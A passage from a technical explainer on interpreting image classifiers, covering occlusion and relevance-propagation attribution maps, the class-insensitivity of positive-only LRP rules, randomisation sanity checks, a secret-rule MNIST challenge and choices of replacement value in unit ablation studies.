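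The method removes one small patch of the image at a time, typically 10×10 pixels. A blank patch could itself look like evidence, so a statistical model fills the gap with ten plausible alternatives based on the surrounding pixels. The network classifies each altered image, and the average probability of the class estimates what the network would answer without knowing the patch. The patch's *weight of evidence* is

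$$\mathrm{WE}=\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}-\log_2\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

where *p* is the original probability of the class and *p′* the probability without the patch. If removing a patch lowers the probability of "7" from 0.9 to 0.8, its weight of evidence is log₂ 9 − log₂ 4, or about +1.2. If removal raises the probability to 0.95, the value is about −1.1. The patch then slides across the image, and each pixel receives the average over all the patches that covered it. The maps use red for evidence in favour and blue for evidence against.

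A blue region often supports a rival class. In the map for an image that GoogLeNet recognised as a cockatoo, the bird's face was red and parts of its body were blue. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the body was evidence for the network's second-ranked class, a white wolf. They also compared maps made before and after softmax in AlexNet, another ImageNet classifier. For an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant, and their maps before softmax looked much the same. After softmax the maps differed, and they showed that the ears separated the three classes. The earlier point that a single class score cannot explain a choice between similar classes therefore applies to pixels too.

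The signs also depend on the size of the patch. Removing single pixels had a measurable effect, but the mix of red and blue was hard to interpret. Larger patches made the maps smoother and eventually blurred them. For some brain scans, Zintgraf and colleagues coloured only the points whose value exceeded 15% of the maximum, so an uncoloured area could still contain weak evidence. The method was also slow, taking 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 for VGG16.

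The same procedure works inside the network. To measure the influence of a unit *h_i* on any later unit *z*, it compares *z* with its expected value when *h_i* is unknown:

$$\mathrm{AD}_i=z(\mathbf h)-\mathbb E_{h_i}\bigl[z(\mathbf h)\bigr]$$

In principle, *z* can be a class score and *h_i* a hidden unit, but the published maps show how pixels affect hidden units in three layers of GoogLeNet. Zintgraf and colleagues averaged the maps for every position in a channel, which again allows opposite effects to cancel. One channel in a middle layer responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. Red in these maps means that a pixel activates the channel, but doesn't show whether the channel supports the class.

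### Tracing one unit's contribution to pixels

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, connect the class, the channel and the pixels in one map. Their method, CRP, is an extension of LRP. Relevance passes down from a class score in the usual way until it reaches the layer of interest. There the software sets the relevance of every channel except the chosen one to zero, and then continues down to the pixels:

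$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j R_j$$

Here *m_j* is 1 for units in the chosen channel and 0 for the others in that layer. If the rules conserve relevance, the pixel values in the map add up to the channel's relevance. Adding the maps for all the layer's channels gives the ordinary LRP heat map. Achtibat and colleagues mostly studied large networks, but they also made such maps for LeNet-5 trained on Fashion-MNIST.

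A pixel's colour in a CRP map depends on both how the pixel affects a unit and how that unit affects the class score. Unit E in the first section's example lowered the score for "1" by 6 points, so the pixels that excite E are blue in a CRP map for "1". The same pixels are red in a map of what activates E, like those of Zintgraf and colleagues.

Four channels in VGG16 all respond to buttons or keys and have similar activation maps on a given photograph, but they contribute differently to the class decision. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons mostly receive positive relevance for "remote control", while a channel for keyboard layouts receives negative relevance. On a laptop, with "laptop" as the target, the signs are almost reversed. The fourth channel receives little or no relevance for either class but matters for "typewriter keyboard". Achtibat and colleagues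 drew the four relevance maps on a common colour scale, so the fourth correctly looks faint. With a separate scale for each map, it could have looked as strong as the others.

Melander and colleagues derive a similar display from gradients. They divide a unit's contribution among the pixels as

$$\tilde C_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

where *x_i* is a pixel, *x′_i* its baseline value, *h_j* the unit's activation and *y* the target. Adding up the pixels gives the unit's contribution under this method, and adding up the units gives the pixel's. With a black baseline, the map has the same blind spot for missing ink described earlier.

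To make their published pictures, they discard negative values, smooth the map, scale it to a maximum of 1, multiply it by seven and cap the values at 1. The result sets how much of the photograph is visible at each pixel. Any pixel with at least a seventh of the maximum contribution therefore appears at full strength, and evidence against the class does not appear.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could use such displays. They trained two VGG16 networks on ImageNet photographs, and one of the networks learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants recruited online, 25 for each method, judged from the explanations whether the border had affected the network's answer.

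| Display | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP maps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients, pixel heat map | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw the integrated-gradients maps did little better than guessing but were the most confident, at about 77%. This group and the LRP group rated their displays the clearest, while the CRP group rated theirs the least clear. So a display that people find easy to read may still mislead them. The CRP group also saw example images for each channel, so it is unclear from the study how much the channel maps alone helped.

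### Diagrams of a whole network

Node-and-link diagrams show how contributions pass from layer to layer. Each node is a unit, and the colour and width of a link can show the sign and size of what one unit passes to another. *CNN Explainer* uses this style to draw a small network that sorts everyday photographs into ten classes with 70.8% accuracy. Links appear when the user points at a unit. Where the tool colours links, the colour shows the weight, so a strongly coloured link may contribute nothing for a particular image.

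LRP supplies suitable values for the links in a diagram of contributions. Each link's value is the sum of the relevance messages from an upper channel to a lower one, over all positions in both channels.

Even a small network has too many links to draw. The example network has 4,096 pairs of channels between its second and third convolutional layers and 262,144 pairs of units between its two fully connected layers. The digit network described earlier was hard to follow even after heavy pruning. Researchers therefore start from one unit and follow its largest links. Achtibat and colleagues started from a VGG16 channel that responds to animals on branches and traced the two most relevant channels in each of the two layers below. On a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, these included channels for horizontal wood and bright feathers.

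Drawing only the most relevant links leaves out negative contributions, as does charting only the highest bars. Achtibat and colleagues note that ranking channels in the reverse order would bring up those that may contradict the class. The effect of leaving out weak links is harder to predict. Voss and colleagues, who usually look at the largest weights, say they do not know how much of a network's behaviour depends on the many small ones.

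### Joining contributions to pictures

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in the online journal Distill, represents each channel with a synthetic picture that strongly activates it, because a label such as "channel 41" means nothing to a reader. Its interactive diagrams of GoogLeNet show the channels that contribute most to a class. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, one of these channels detects floppy ears. Clicking on a channel shows the channels in lower layers that contributed to it and those in higher layers that it supports.

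The scores in these diagrams are activation times gradient. According to the article, the same interface could use almost any other attribution method. A second kind of diagram adds up contributions by position instead of by channel. Max pooling made the gradients for these maps noisy, so the designers spread each gradient over the pooled block in proportion to the activations, then removed a remaining checkerboard pattern. These changes make the maps easier to read, but the maps no longer show the network's exact gradient.

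Pointing at a channel displays a map of its activations over the photograph, along with the classes it supports most. The bright areas show where the channel was active, not whether it supported the class there, and in some of them it may have lowered the class's score.

According to the article, some channels respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars, so one picture can misrepresent them. Attribution can also depend on the path from the baseline to the image. The article describes attribution as reliable between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear, and less certain between layers that are further apart.

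Achtibat and colleagues select real images on which a channel has the highest relevance to a class, rather than the highest activation. The two can differ widely. For one ResNet channel, their correlation was only 0.111. Selecting by relevance also shows that a channel can have different uses. One VGG16 channel helped to recognise safes and several other objects by the lettering of watermarks on the photographs, but it also helped with a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

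The Distill article reduces the number of pictures by combining channels and positions that behave alike into a few groups. A researcher can form the groups to preserve the activations, the gradients or the contributions, and each choice produces different groups. The researcher must form new groups for each image.

### CODEC: contributions across 50,000 images

Melander and colleagues (ICLR 2026) look for groups of channels that recur across images. Their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), calculates each channel's contribution and then divides a layer's contributions into recurring patterns called modes.

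This section uses the contributions described earlier, which were computed with integrated gradients on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ResNet-50's top class score as the target. Computing them for all 16 blocks took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

To measure how far a few channels dominate, they used the Hoyer index. For *n* channels with contributions *c_k*, it is

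$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_k|c_k|\Big/\sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}{\sqrt n-1}$$

The index is 0 when all contributions are equally large and 1 when only one channel contributes. By this measure, contributions became sparser towards the output, as mentioned in the first section. The results were similar in every block when the target was the difference between the top two class scores, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on explaining a single class score.

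As noted in the first section, a channel's positive and negative contributions match more closely in early layers than in later ones. An early channel that strongly supported the answer at some positions tended to oppose it strongly at others. A chart of summed contributions would therefore hide more of the activity in early layers than in late ones.

This result depends on separating positive and negative contributions before summing over positions, as the main text describes. A formula in the supplement instead sums each channel's contributions over positions first, then assigns the total to the positive or negative side. Under that formula, one of the two values would be zero on any image, so they could not rise together. For vision transformers, the supplement describes splitting first and says that this matches the treatment of convolutional networks, so the formula may be a slip. Anyone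 repeating the analysis would need to check the code.

#### Modes

Melander and colleagues found the modes by training a sparse autoencoder for each layer. This is a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a limited number of active components. The input is the list of channel contributions for one image, and each component is a mode, a set of channels that tend to contribute together. The reconstructions accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the contributions across a wide range of settings. Later layers had more modes that tracked a particular class.

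The modes contain only positive contributions, so they can show which channels jointly support a violin or a panda, but not which ones jointly rule it out. They would leave out much of the decision in a digit network that works partly by elimination, like the sparse one described earlier.

#### Removing and preserving modes

If a mode drives a class, removing its channels should reduce accuracy on that class more than on others. Melander and colleagues found the mode that best tracked a class, removed a growing share of its most prominent channels, and compared accuracy on that class with accuracy on an unrelated one. In tests on four blocks of ResNet-50, with 25% and 50% of the channels removed, the loss of accuracy was more specific to the chosen class in deeper blocks. This held for every autoencoder setting they tried.

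They also tested a broader category by combining all modes whose strength correlated above 0.2 with the presence of a dog. Removing this combined mode's channels in blocks 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only these channels, the network could still identify dogs, but its accuracy on everything else fell almost to zero.

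The removal test is the stronger evidence, because the network could still recognize other classes after the removal. The preservation result may have a simpler explanation, since a network that labeled every image as a dog would produce the same result if any breed counts as correct.

Tests on a vision transformer compared modes made from contributions with modes made from activations. The tests ran six trials per layer, each using ten random classes, with ten images from each and ten from an unrelated class. Removing contribution modes from the representation each block passes to the next damaged the chosen class more selectively than removing activation modes did. In the deeper half of the network, removing activation modes hurt the unrelated classes more than the chosen one, so the components most active for a class were not the ones that supported it.

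The effects were weaker inside the blocks. Removing a block's entire fully connected part or its entire attention part, which exchanges information between image regions, lowered performance by only about 10%, because information also flows around these parts. In the last few layers, removing attention modes lowered performance by about half that much.

ResNet-50 is far larger than a digit classifier, and its final blocks each output 2,048 channels. The example network has only 64 channels per convolutional layer, so a researcher could plot every channel's positive and negative totals without grouping them first. The network closest to this size in Melander and colleagues' work has three layers, with eight channels in each of the first two, and predicts how 4 to 17 retinal cells respond to natural scenes. In one analysis, they measured how much each channel contributed to the unexpectedness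 of the cells' combined response, so a negative contribution meant that the channel made the response less unexpected.

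## Do the scores depend on the class and on what the network has learned?

If an attribution method explains why a network classified an image as "4", its scores should change when a researcher computes them for "9" instead, and when the network's weights change. With some LRP rules, the scores change little in either case.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) compared LRP's pixel maps for different classes on the same image. They used three ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet) and applied the positive-only rule in every layer above the first. For each image, they drew one map for each of the network's top three classes and a fourth map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African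 elephant" each highlighted both animals.

Hidden units had the same problem. When Gu and colleagues passed back the activations of eight units in VGG16's lowest fully connected layer, one unit at a time, they got eight nearly identical maps.

Their explanation was that the class doesn't affect which units are active or which positions max pooling selects, so relevance for any class reaches the same pixels. This can't be the whole reason, because the basic rule sends relevance through the same units and positions, yet its maps differ between classes.

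### How positive-only relevance loses the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces the problem to the lack of negative shares. Suppose the relevance for "4" starts entirely at unit A and the relevance for "9" entirely at unit B. A passes 70% of its relevance to the first of two units in the layer below and 30% to the second, while B passes 40% and 60%. If every layer has the same proportions, the two digits' relevance spreads out as follows.

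| Layers down | Relevance for "4" | Relevance for "9" | Gap at the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 / 30 | 40 / 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 61 / 39 | 52 / 48 | 9 |
| 3 | 58.3 / 41.7 | 55.6 / 44.4 | 2.7 |

Each step averages the two patterns a little more, but negative shares can prevent this. For example, if A passed +150% to the first unit and −50% to the second, and B did the reverse, the gap would double at every layer.

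Sixt and colleagues write each layer's shares as a matrix and prove that, under mild conditions, the product of many non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\;\to\;c\,\gamma^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by any starting relevance *v* gives *c*(γᵀ*v*), which is the fixed pattern *c* times a single number. The upper layers, including the one that chooses the class, can then change only the scale and sign of the map. The proof requires the paths through the network to overlap. With 1×1 filters, for example, each position has its own path, so the patterns converge only within each position.

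To measure the size of this effect in practice, they replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two random patterns, passed both down and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They tested 200 images on each of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Even in the small network, the median similarity under the positive-only rule was within a millionth of 1. That network has as many layers of weights as the example digit network, so the problem does not require a very deep network.

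| Rule | What Sixt and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Positive-only | Converges |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG16 |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | On VGG16, upper layers affect the brightness of whole regions but not the detail within them; on ResNet-50, still converges |
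| Basic rule | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

Still larger values of α and β avoid convergence but make the maps noisy. Integrated gradients also avoids convergence, because it averages ordinary gradients. DeepLIFT avoids it because its positive and negative contributions can affect each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The epsilon rule should also avoid convergence if ε is small, since it then stays close to the basic rule.

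Hidden units' scores become less specific to the class the further the layer is from the output. A unit in the last hidden layer has its own weight to each digit, so its scores for "4" and "9" are fully separate. Channels in the first convolutional layer are the most likely to have similar scores for different digits. A researcher can check any layer by calculating its units' scores for two digits and comparing how closely the two lists agree.

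### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP as a fix. It makes one map for the target class in the usual way, and a second by dividing the same starting score equally among all the other classes and passing it back through the network. It then subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative pixels to zero. Another version makes the second map by reversing the signs of the target class's last-layer weights, so that relevance starts from the units that count against the class.

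Equal division treats an implausible class as harshly as a close rival. Iwana and colleagues show with a small invented network that a unit with a strong connection to the target can lose all its relevance this way. Their softmax-gradient LRP instead penalises each rival in proportion to its probability, using the slopes given earlier. With the earlier scores of 2.5 for "4", 2.1 for "9" and 1.0 for "7", the methods start from these values:

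| Output unit | LRP | Contrastive LRP | Softmax-gradient LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.25 |
| "9" | 0 | −1.25 | −0.19 |
| "7" | 0 | −1.25 | −0.06 |

The starting values sum to zero in both repairs, so the pattern that all classes share cancels out. But the layers below still use the positive-only rule, and Sixt and colleagues point out that contrastive LRP does not stop the convergence. In the example with A and B, subtracting the map for "9" from the map for "4" three layers down leaves only +2.7 and −2.7. A display that rescales its colours will show this small remainder in its strongest colours. The final step of setting negative values to zero should be skipped when using these repairs to score hidden units, because it discards the evidence against the digit.

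#### How much the repairs helped

Gu and colleagues covered a 9×9 patch around the most relevant pixel with average values and measured how much the output for the correct class fell, on average, across the ImageNet validation images.

| How the patch was chosen | Fall on AlexNet | Fall on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, score divided among other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
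| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The repair increased the fall by 25% to 29% on AlexNet but only 4% to 5% on VGG16. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, did best on VGG16 even though its maps are known to depend little on the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method can do well on this test by finding that object, whatever class the researcher asks about.

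Iwana and colleagues therefore repeated the test on VGG16, targeting the network's second most probable class. Softmax-gradient LRP lowered that class's probability the most at every patch size from 1×1 to 9×9, and contrastive LRP also beat ordinary LRP. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary LRP raised the probability, which suggests the patch lay on the object belonging to the top class. This is better evidence of class discrimination, though they published the gains only as graphs.

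The advantage comes partly from the choice of test. In their review of Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, Eriksson and colleagues remark that a method that starts from a class's probability will naturally do well on a test that measures that probability, and the same applies here. The subtraction can also remove too much. Softmax-gradient LRP did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce among other food. According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), both repairs often remove important parts of the target object, and sometimes all of it.

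Contrastive LRP also separated the maps of most of the eight hidden units. In an image of a toyshop, the maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda, though two units shared a tiger. When Gu and colleagues covered the patch most relevant to one unit, that unit's activation usually fell more than the others' did. Such checks on individual hidden units are rare, but this one tests what activates the units, not what they contribute to the score for "toyshop".

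### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so a good attribution method should give different maps for it than for the original network.

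Both tests used small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the random-weights test also used Inception-v3. One of the small networks was convolutional, with 32 filters in its first layer, 64 in its second and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed. But the maps from their own version of guided backpropagation still stayed the same when the last layer changed.

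The results for integrated gradients and input times gradient depended on whether the pixel scores kept their signs. When Inception-v3 had random weights, the outline of a bird remained visible in both methods' maps, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated with the originals. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the pixel values. On MNIST the background is zero, so every map has the shape of the digit, even if the gradient is pure noise.

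Activation times gradient gives zero to every inactive hidden unit, whatever the weights above it. Two networks with the same lower layers will therefore have many zero scores in common, even if one has random upper layers. A fair test should compare the signed scores of active units only.

#### What randomisation can't measure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* against ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change. Several of them developed LRP, but their arguments don't depend on that. One of these arguments is that a method producing pure noise would get an excellent result, because two random maps don't resemble each other. Noisy gradients get the same unearned advantage.

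Their other argument is that randomising only the layers above a hidden unit leaves its activation unchanged, and large activations still tend to have large effects. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the weights above are random with a mean of zero. If the first group's total contribution is positive, then by their formula the chance that the second group contributes more is about 3% or less. Scores can therefore keep much of their pattern after randomisation without being wrong.

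Binder and colleagues also took 1,000 ImageNet images and covered the parts each method rated most relevant with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found regions that mattered more to the network's output than those found by plain gradients, input times gradient or integrated gradients. They conclude that randomising the weights can show whether a method responds to them at all, but can't rank the methods that do.

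That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't justify the positive-only rule. A method can score well on the blurring test, as on Gu and colleagues' patch test, by finding the main object. Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class and a random class without changing any weights, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. A map that stays the same for every class may still show where the object is, but it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

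*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for each network, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. So whether guided backpropagation passes may depend on whether the images contain something the network should ignore. Standard MNIST images are a weak test of this because they contain only one digit.

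### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests still mostly examine scores for inputs. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises weights from the top layer down and compares maps on 565 ImageNet images. It drops the similarity index that Binder and colleagues criticised, but one of its two remaining measures ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, which discards the sign.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the insensitive maps differently, as representations of the input information that the network used rather than scores of each input's importance. On this view the maps are useful, but not as measures of contribution.

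Tests with a known answer avoid some of the arguments about randomisation. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) planted signals in artificial graphs and checked whether LRP found the right nodes. For structured signals, the epsilon and gamma rules ranked a correct node first every time and placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on correct nodes. The alpha-beta and positive-only rules did worse, although the classifier was equally accurate. When the signal was sparse, every rule ranked a correct node first only about 27% to 33% of the time. These networks classified graphs, so the figures may not apply to digits, but the order of the rules fits the convergence argument.

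*Feature salience* (2026) added watermarks to some test images and changed the brightness of others, then compared five attribution methods, including two LRP rules, with two baselines that did not use the network. It concludes in its full title that salience, "not task-informativeness", drives the explanations.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers hidden and output units, but it tests metrics for judging descriptions of what a unit detects, not contribution scores. It treats passing its checks as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. Likewise, unit scores that pass a randomisation test may still be poor.

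### A digit network with a secret rule

A public challenge in 2023 tested more strictly whether unit-level evidence can reveal what a network has learned. The organiser trained a small convolutional network on MNIST images labelled class 0 or class 1 by a secret rule, and asked participants to work out the rule. Participants had the network and the images but not the labels. They also knew that the network was 95.58% accurate, that the rule was simple and that a particular handwritten 1 was a clue.

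The team that solved it began with the last hidden layer, which had 200 units. For each unit, they subtracted one class's weight from the other's and multiplied the difference by the unit's typical activation. Every important unit pushed towards class 1, which suggested that class 0 was the default.

The team reduced the 200 activations to the two directions in which they varied most. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. This showed that the units served two different functions, which the contributions alone could not show. The team then generated a synthetic image to activate each unit as strongly as possible. The units responsible for one arm responded to a shape like a 1, and those responsible for the other responded to its negative, with light and dark reversed.

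The team concluded that the rule compares each image with the clue. Images very similar to the clue or very different from it belong to class 1, and those in between belong to class 0. The final rule subtracts 0.5 from each pixel of the clue, multiplies each result by the corresponding image pixel and adds up the products. Totals between −17,305 and −7,762 give class 0. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, and the organiser confirmed the solution.

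The team also intervened on the units, because agreement with the outputs does not prove that they work as described. It sorted the 200 units into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing useful. Setting units to zero gave misleading results, because the detectors of the negative were normally below zero when they detected nothing. Raising them to zero shifted the network slightly towards class 1, which was enough to move almost every image into that class. The team instead removed units by setting each to the lowest value it took on any image. On images that resembled the negative, removing its detectors reduced agreement with the network's original answers to chance, while removing the detectors of the 1 had little effect. On images that resembled the 1, the results were reversed.

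In a final test, the team replaced all 200 activations at once with values from other images that should be interchangeable if the explanation was right. The network kept 93% to 94% of its original answers. This supports the explanation much more strongly than a plausible-looking map would, though it leaves the rest of the answers unexplained. The test covers only a two-class problem and the last hidden layer, where contributions are easiest to calculate, so it provides little evidence about how well LRP scores units in earlier layers.

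### Training a network on its relevance scores

Relevance is a differentiable function of the weights, so training can change where in the image it falls. One experimenter hoped to use this to stop networks from relying on the wrong part of an image, as in the old story of a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. The experimenter planned to mark the animal in each training image and reward the network for placing its relevance there. Once trained, the network would not need marked images.

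The idea failed when the experimenter tried it on a smaller problem based on MNIST. The network learned to satisfy the relevance measure without making the intended change. The published account includes no accuracy figures and no explanation of how this happened.

If the measure uses a single class score, a network could easily put relevance in the right place by adding the same function of the marked region to every class's score. This would not change the probabilities or the network's reliance on the background. Using the difference between two class scores would prevent this. Other ways to mislead the measure could remain, especially with the positive-only rule, which can assign relevance to a unit whose effects on the score cancel out.

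One failed attempt doesn't rule out the approach. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also uses LRP to reduce background bias, and describes the rules as differentiable and taking little compute. But once a network has been trained on its relevance scores, those scores are no longer independent evidence of what it uses. A better check is to change the background and see whether the network's answers change.

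## What happens to each class when a unit is removed?

A researcher can test a hidden unit by replacing its activation and checking whether the network's predictions change. The result of this ablation depends on the replacement value and on what the researcher measures.

A class score reflects even small effects of removing a unit, whereas accuracy changes only when an image's classification becomes right or wrong. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which classes are affected. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the MNIST test set, so removing a unit that the network needs for only one digit can't lower overall accuracy by much more than ten percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every image of that digit. Measuring accuracy separately for each class makes such a unit easy to spot.

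### What to put in the unit's place

Setting a unit's activation to zero is the simplest form of ablation and, according to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), the most common, but it can mislead. Suppose a unit outputs 9 on every image and has a weight of 1 to "7" and zero to the other digits. The unit never varies, so it can't help tell digits apart, and the bias for "7" will have adjusted to it during training. Setting the unit to zero lowers the score for "7" by 9 on every image, and the network stops recognising 7s. The unit then looks like a detector of 7s. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) explains more generally that zero can be so unusual for a unit that it acts as a strong signal to the units above.

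A correction to the biases solves this. When a researcher removes unit *k*, each unit *j* that it feeds gets a new bias,

$$\tilde b_j=b_j+\bar a_k\,w_{kj}$$

where *ā_k* is the removed unit's average activation over the training images. In the example, the bias for "7" rises by 9 and no score changes. If the unit does vary, unit *j*'s sum changes by (*ā_k* − *a_k*)*w_kj*, so the disturbance is largest on images where the unit is far from its average. For a convolutional channel, the correction is the average activation times the sum of the weights that read the channel. It is only approximate near the edges of the image, where part of the filter covers padding.

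Correcting the biases has the same effect as replacing the activation with its mean. Researchers have proposed several other replacements, including optimal ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists.

| Replacement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Needs no data | The unit may never output zero |
| Mean activation | Removing a constant unit does no harm | The unit may never output its mean |
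| Value from another image (resampling) | The unit really does take this value | Results vary with the image, so the test needs many draws |
| Most common activation | Typical of the unit | Ignores how large its other values are |
| Constant that minimises the network's loss | Does the least damage of any constant | The researcher has to search for it |

Replacing a unit's output with its mean can give different results from resampling it from other images. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on half the images and 4 on the other half, and feeds a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −3. The mean of 2 never activates the ReLU unit, but resampled values activate it half the time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, describes resampling as probably the most principled choice because every replacement is an activation that occurs naturally.

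The result also depends on which images supply the mean or the resampled activation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both methods delete only the information that varies across those images. Replacing a unit's activation on one 4 with its activation on another 4 therefore keeps much of the unit's information about 4s in general. To remove the evidence for "4", the replacement should come from images of all ten digits.

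Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. One possible reason is that many ReLU units output zero for most images. If a unit outputs 10 on one class in ten and zero on the others, its mean is 1, so using the mean adds a weak false signal on the nine images in ten where the unit would normally output zero. In the digit network with the secret rule, zero was the misleading choice because some of the detectors normally had negative activations.

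The choice of replacement value matters more when a researcher replaces most of a network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested a set of transformer components that mattered for a prediction. Replacing only those components with zero, the mean or resampled values gave results within seven points of each other. When the experimenters instead replaced everything except those components, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling.

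Morcos and colleagues remove a unit by fixing its activation directly, while Meyes and colleagues set its incoming weights and bias to zero. In a plain ReLU network, both methods give an activation of zero. If batch normalisation follows the filter, however, setting the filter's weights to zero can leave the channel with a constant nonzero output, unless the researcher also switches off the normalisation step.

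### Removing single units from a digit network

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and an accuracy of 94.6%. They removed each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer in turn and tested the network on all 10,000 test images. To remove a unit, they set its incoming weights to zero, which was equivalent to deleting it because the network had no biases.

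| Unit removed | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on individual digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points, 6 and 8 about 30, the rest less than 10 |
| 3 | −25.4 | 5 gained 5.7 points |
| 20 | −14.6 | Errors mostly on certain 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | −11.6 | Damage almost entirely to 1 |
| 6 | −1.4 | Little effect |

Removing unit 11, 13 or 18 had as little effect as removing unit 6, so any one of these four units, a fifth of the layer, was close to dispensable on its own. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, less than half the drop for unit 3 but about the largest possible for a unit that serves a single digit. Unit 19 would therefore fall well down a ranking by overall accuracy, even though the network could hardly recognise a 1 without it.

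After unit 3 was removed, the network classified about 50 more 5s correctly. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had produced a trade-off in which the network got a few digits wrong in order to get many more right. But the damaged network may have just answered "5" more often. A network that always answered "5" would be right on every 5 and wrong on every other digit. Counting how many other digits the damaged network mistook for 5s would help distinguish the two explanations, and the same check is useful whenever accuracy on a class improves after a unit is removed.

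The incoming weights of the four dispensable units also had roughly the same distribution after training as before it. To see whether this pattern was general, the experimenters trained 20 more networks from different random starts and compared the weights of all 400 first-layer units before and after training. Removing a unit tended to do more damage the more its weight distribution had changed. The size of this change is therefore a rough guide to a unit's importance that requires no test images, though it does not show which digits depend on the unit.

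Across the 20 networks, the choice of which unit to remove made more difference to how well a network classified 1s and 4s than to how well it classified 2s. Some networks did not follow this pattern, so two networks with the same design and training data can divide the digits differently among their units.

### Removing two units at once

Removing one unit at a time can miss redundancy, as it did with units B and C in the first section. Meyes and colleagues therefore removed pairs of units from the first hidden layer and looked for cases where removing both did more damage than the two single removals added together. They interpreted the extra damage as a sign of redundancy.

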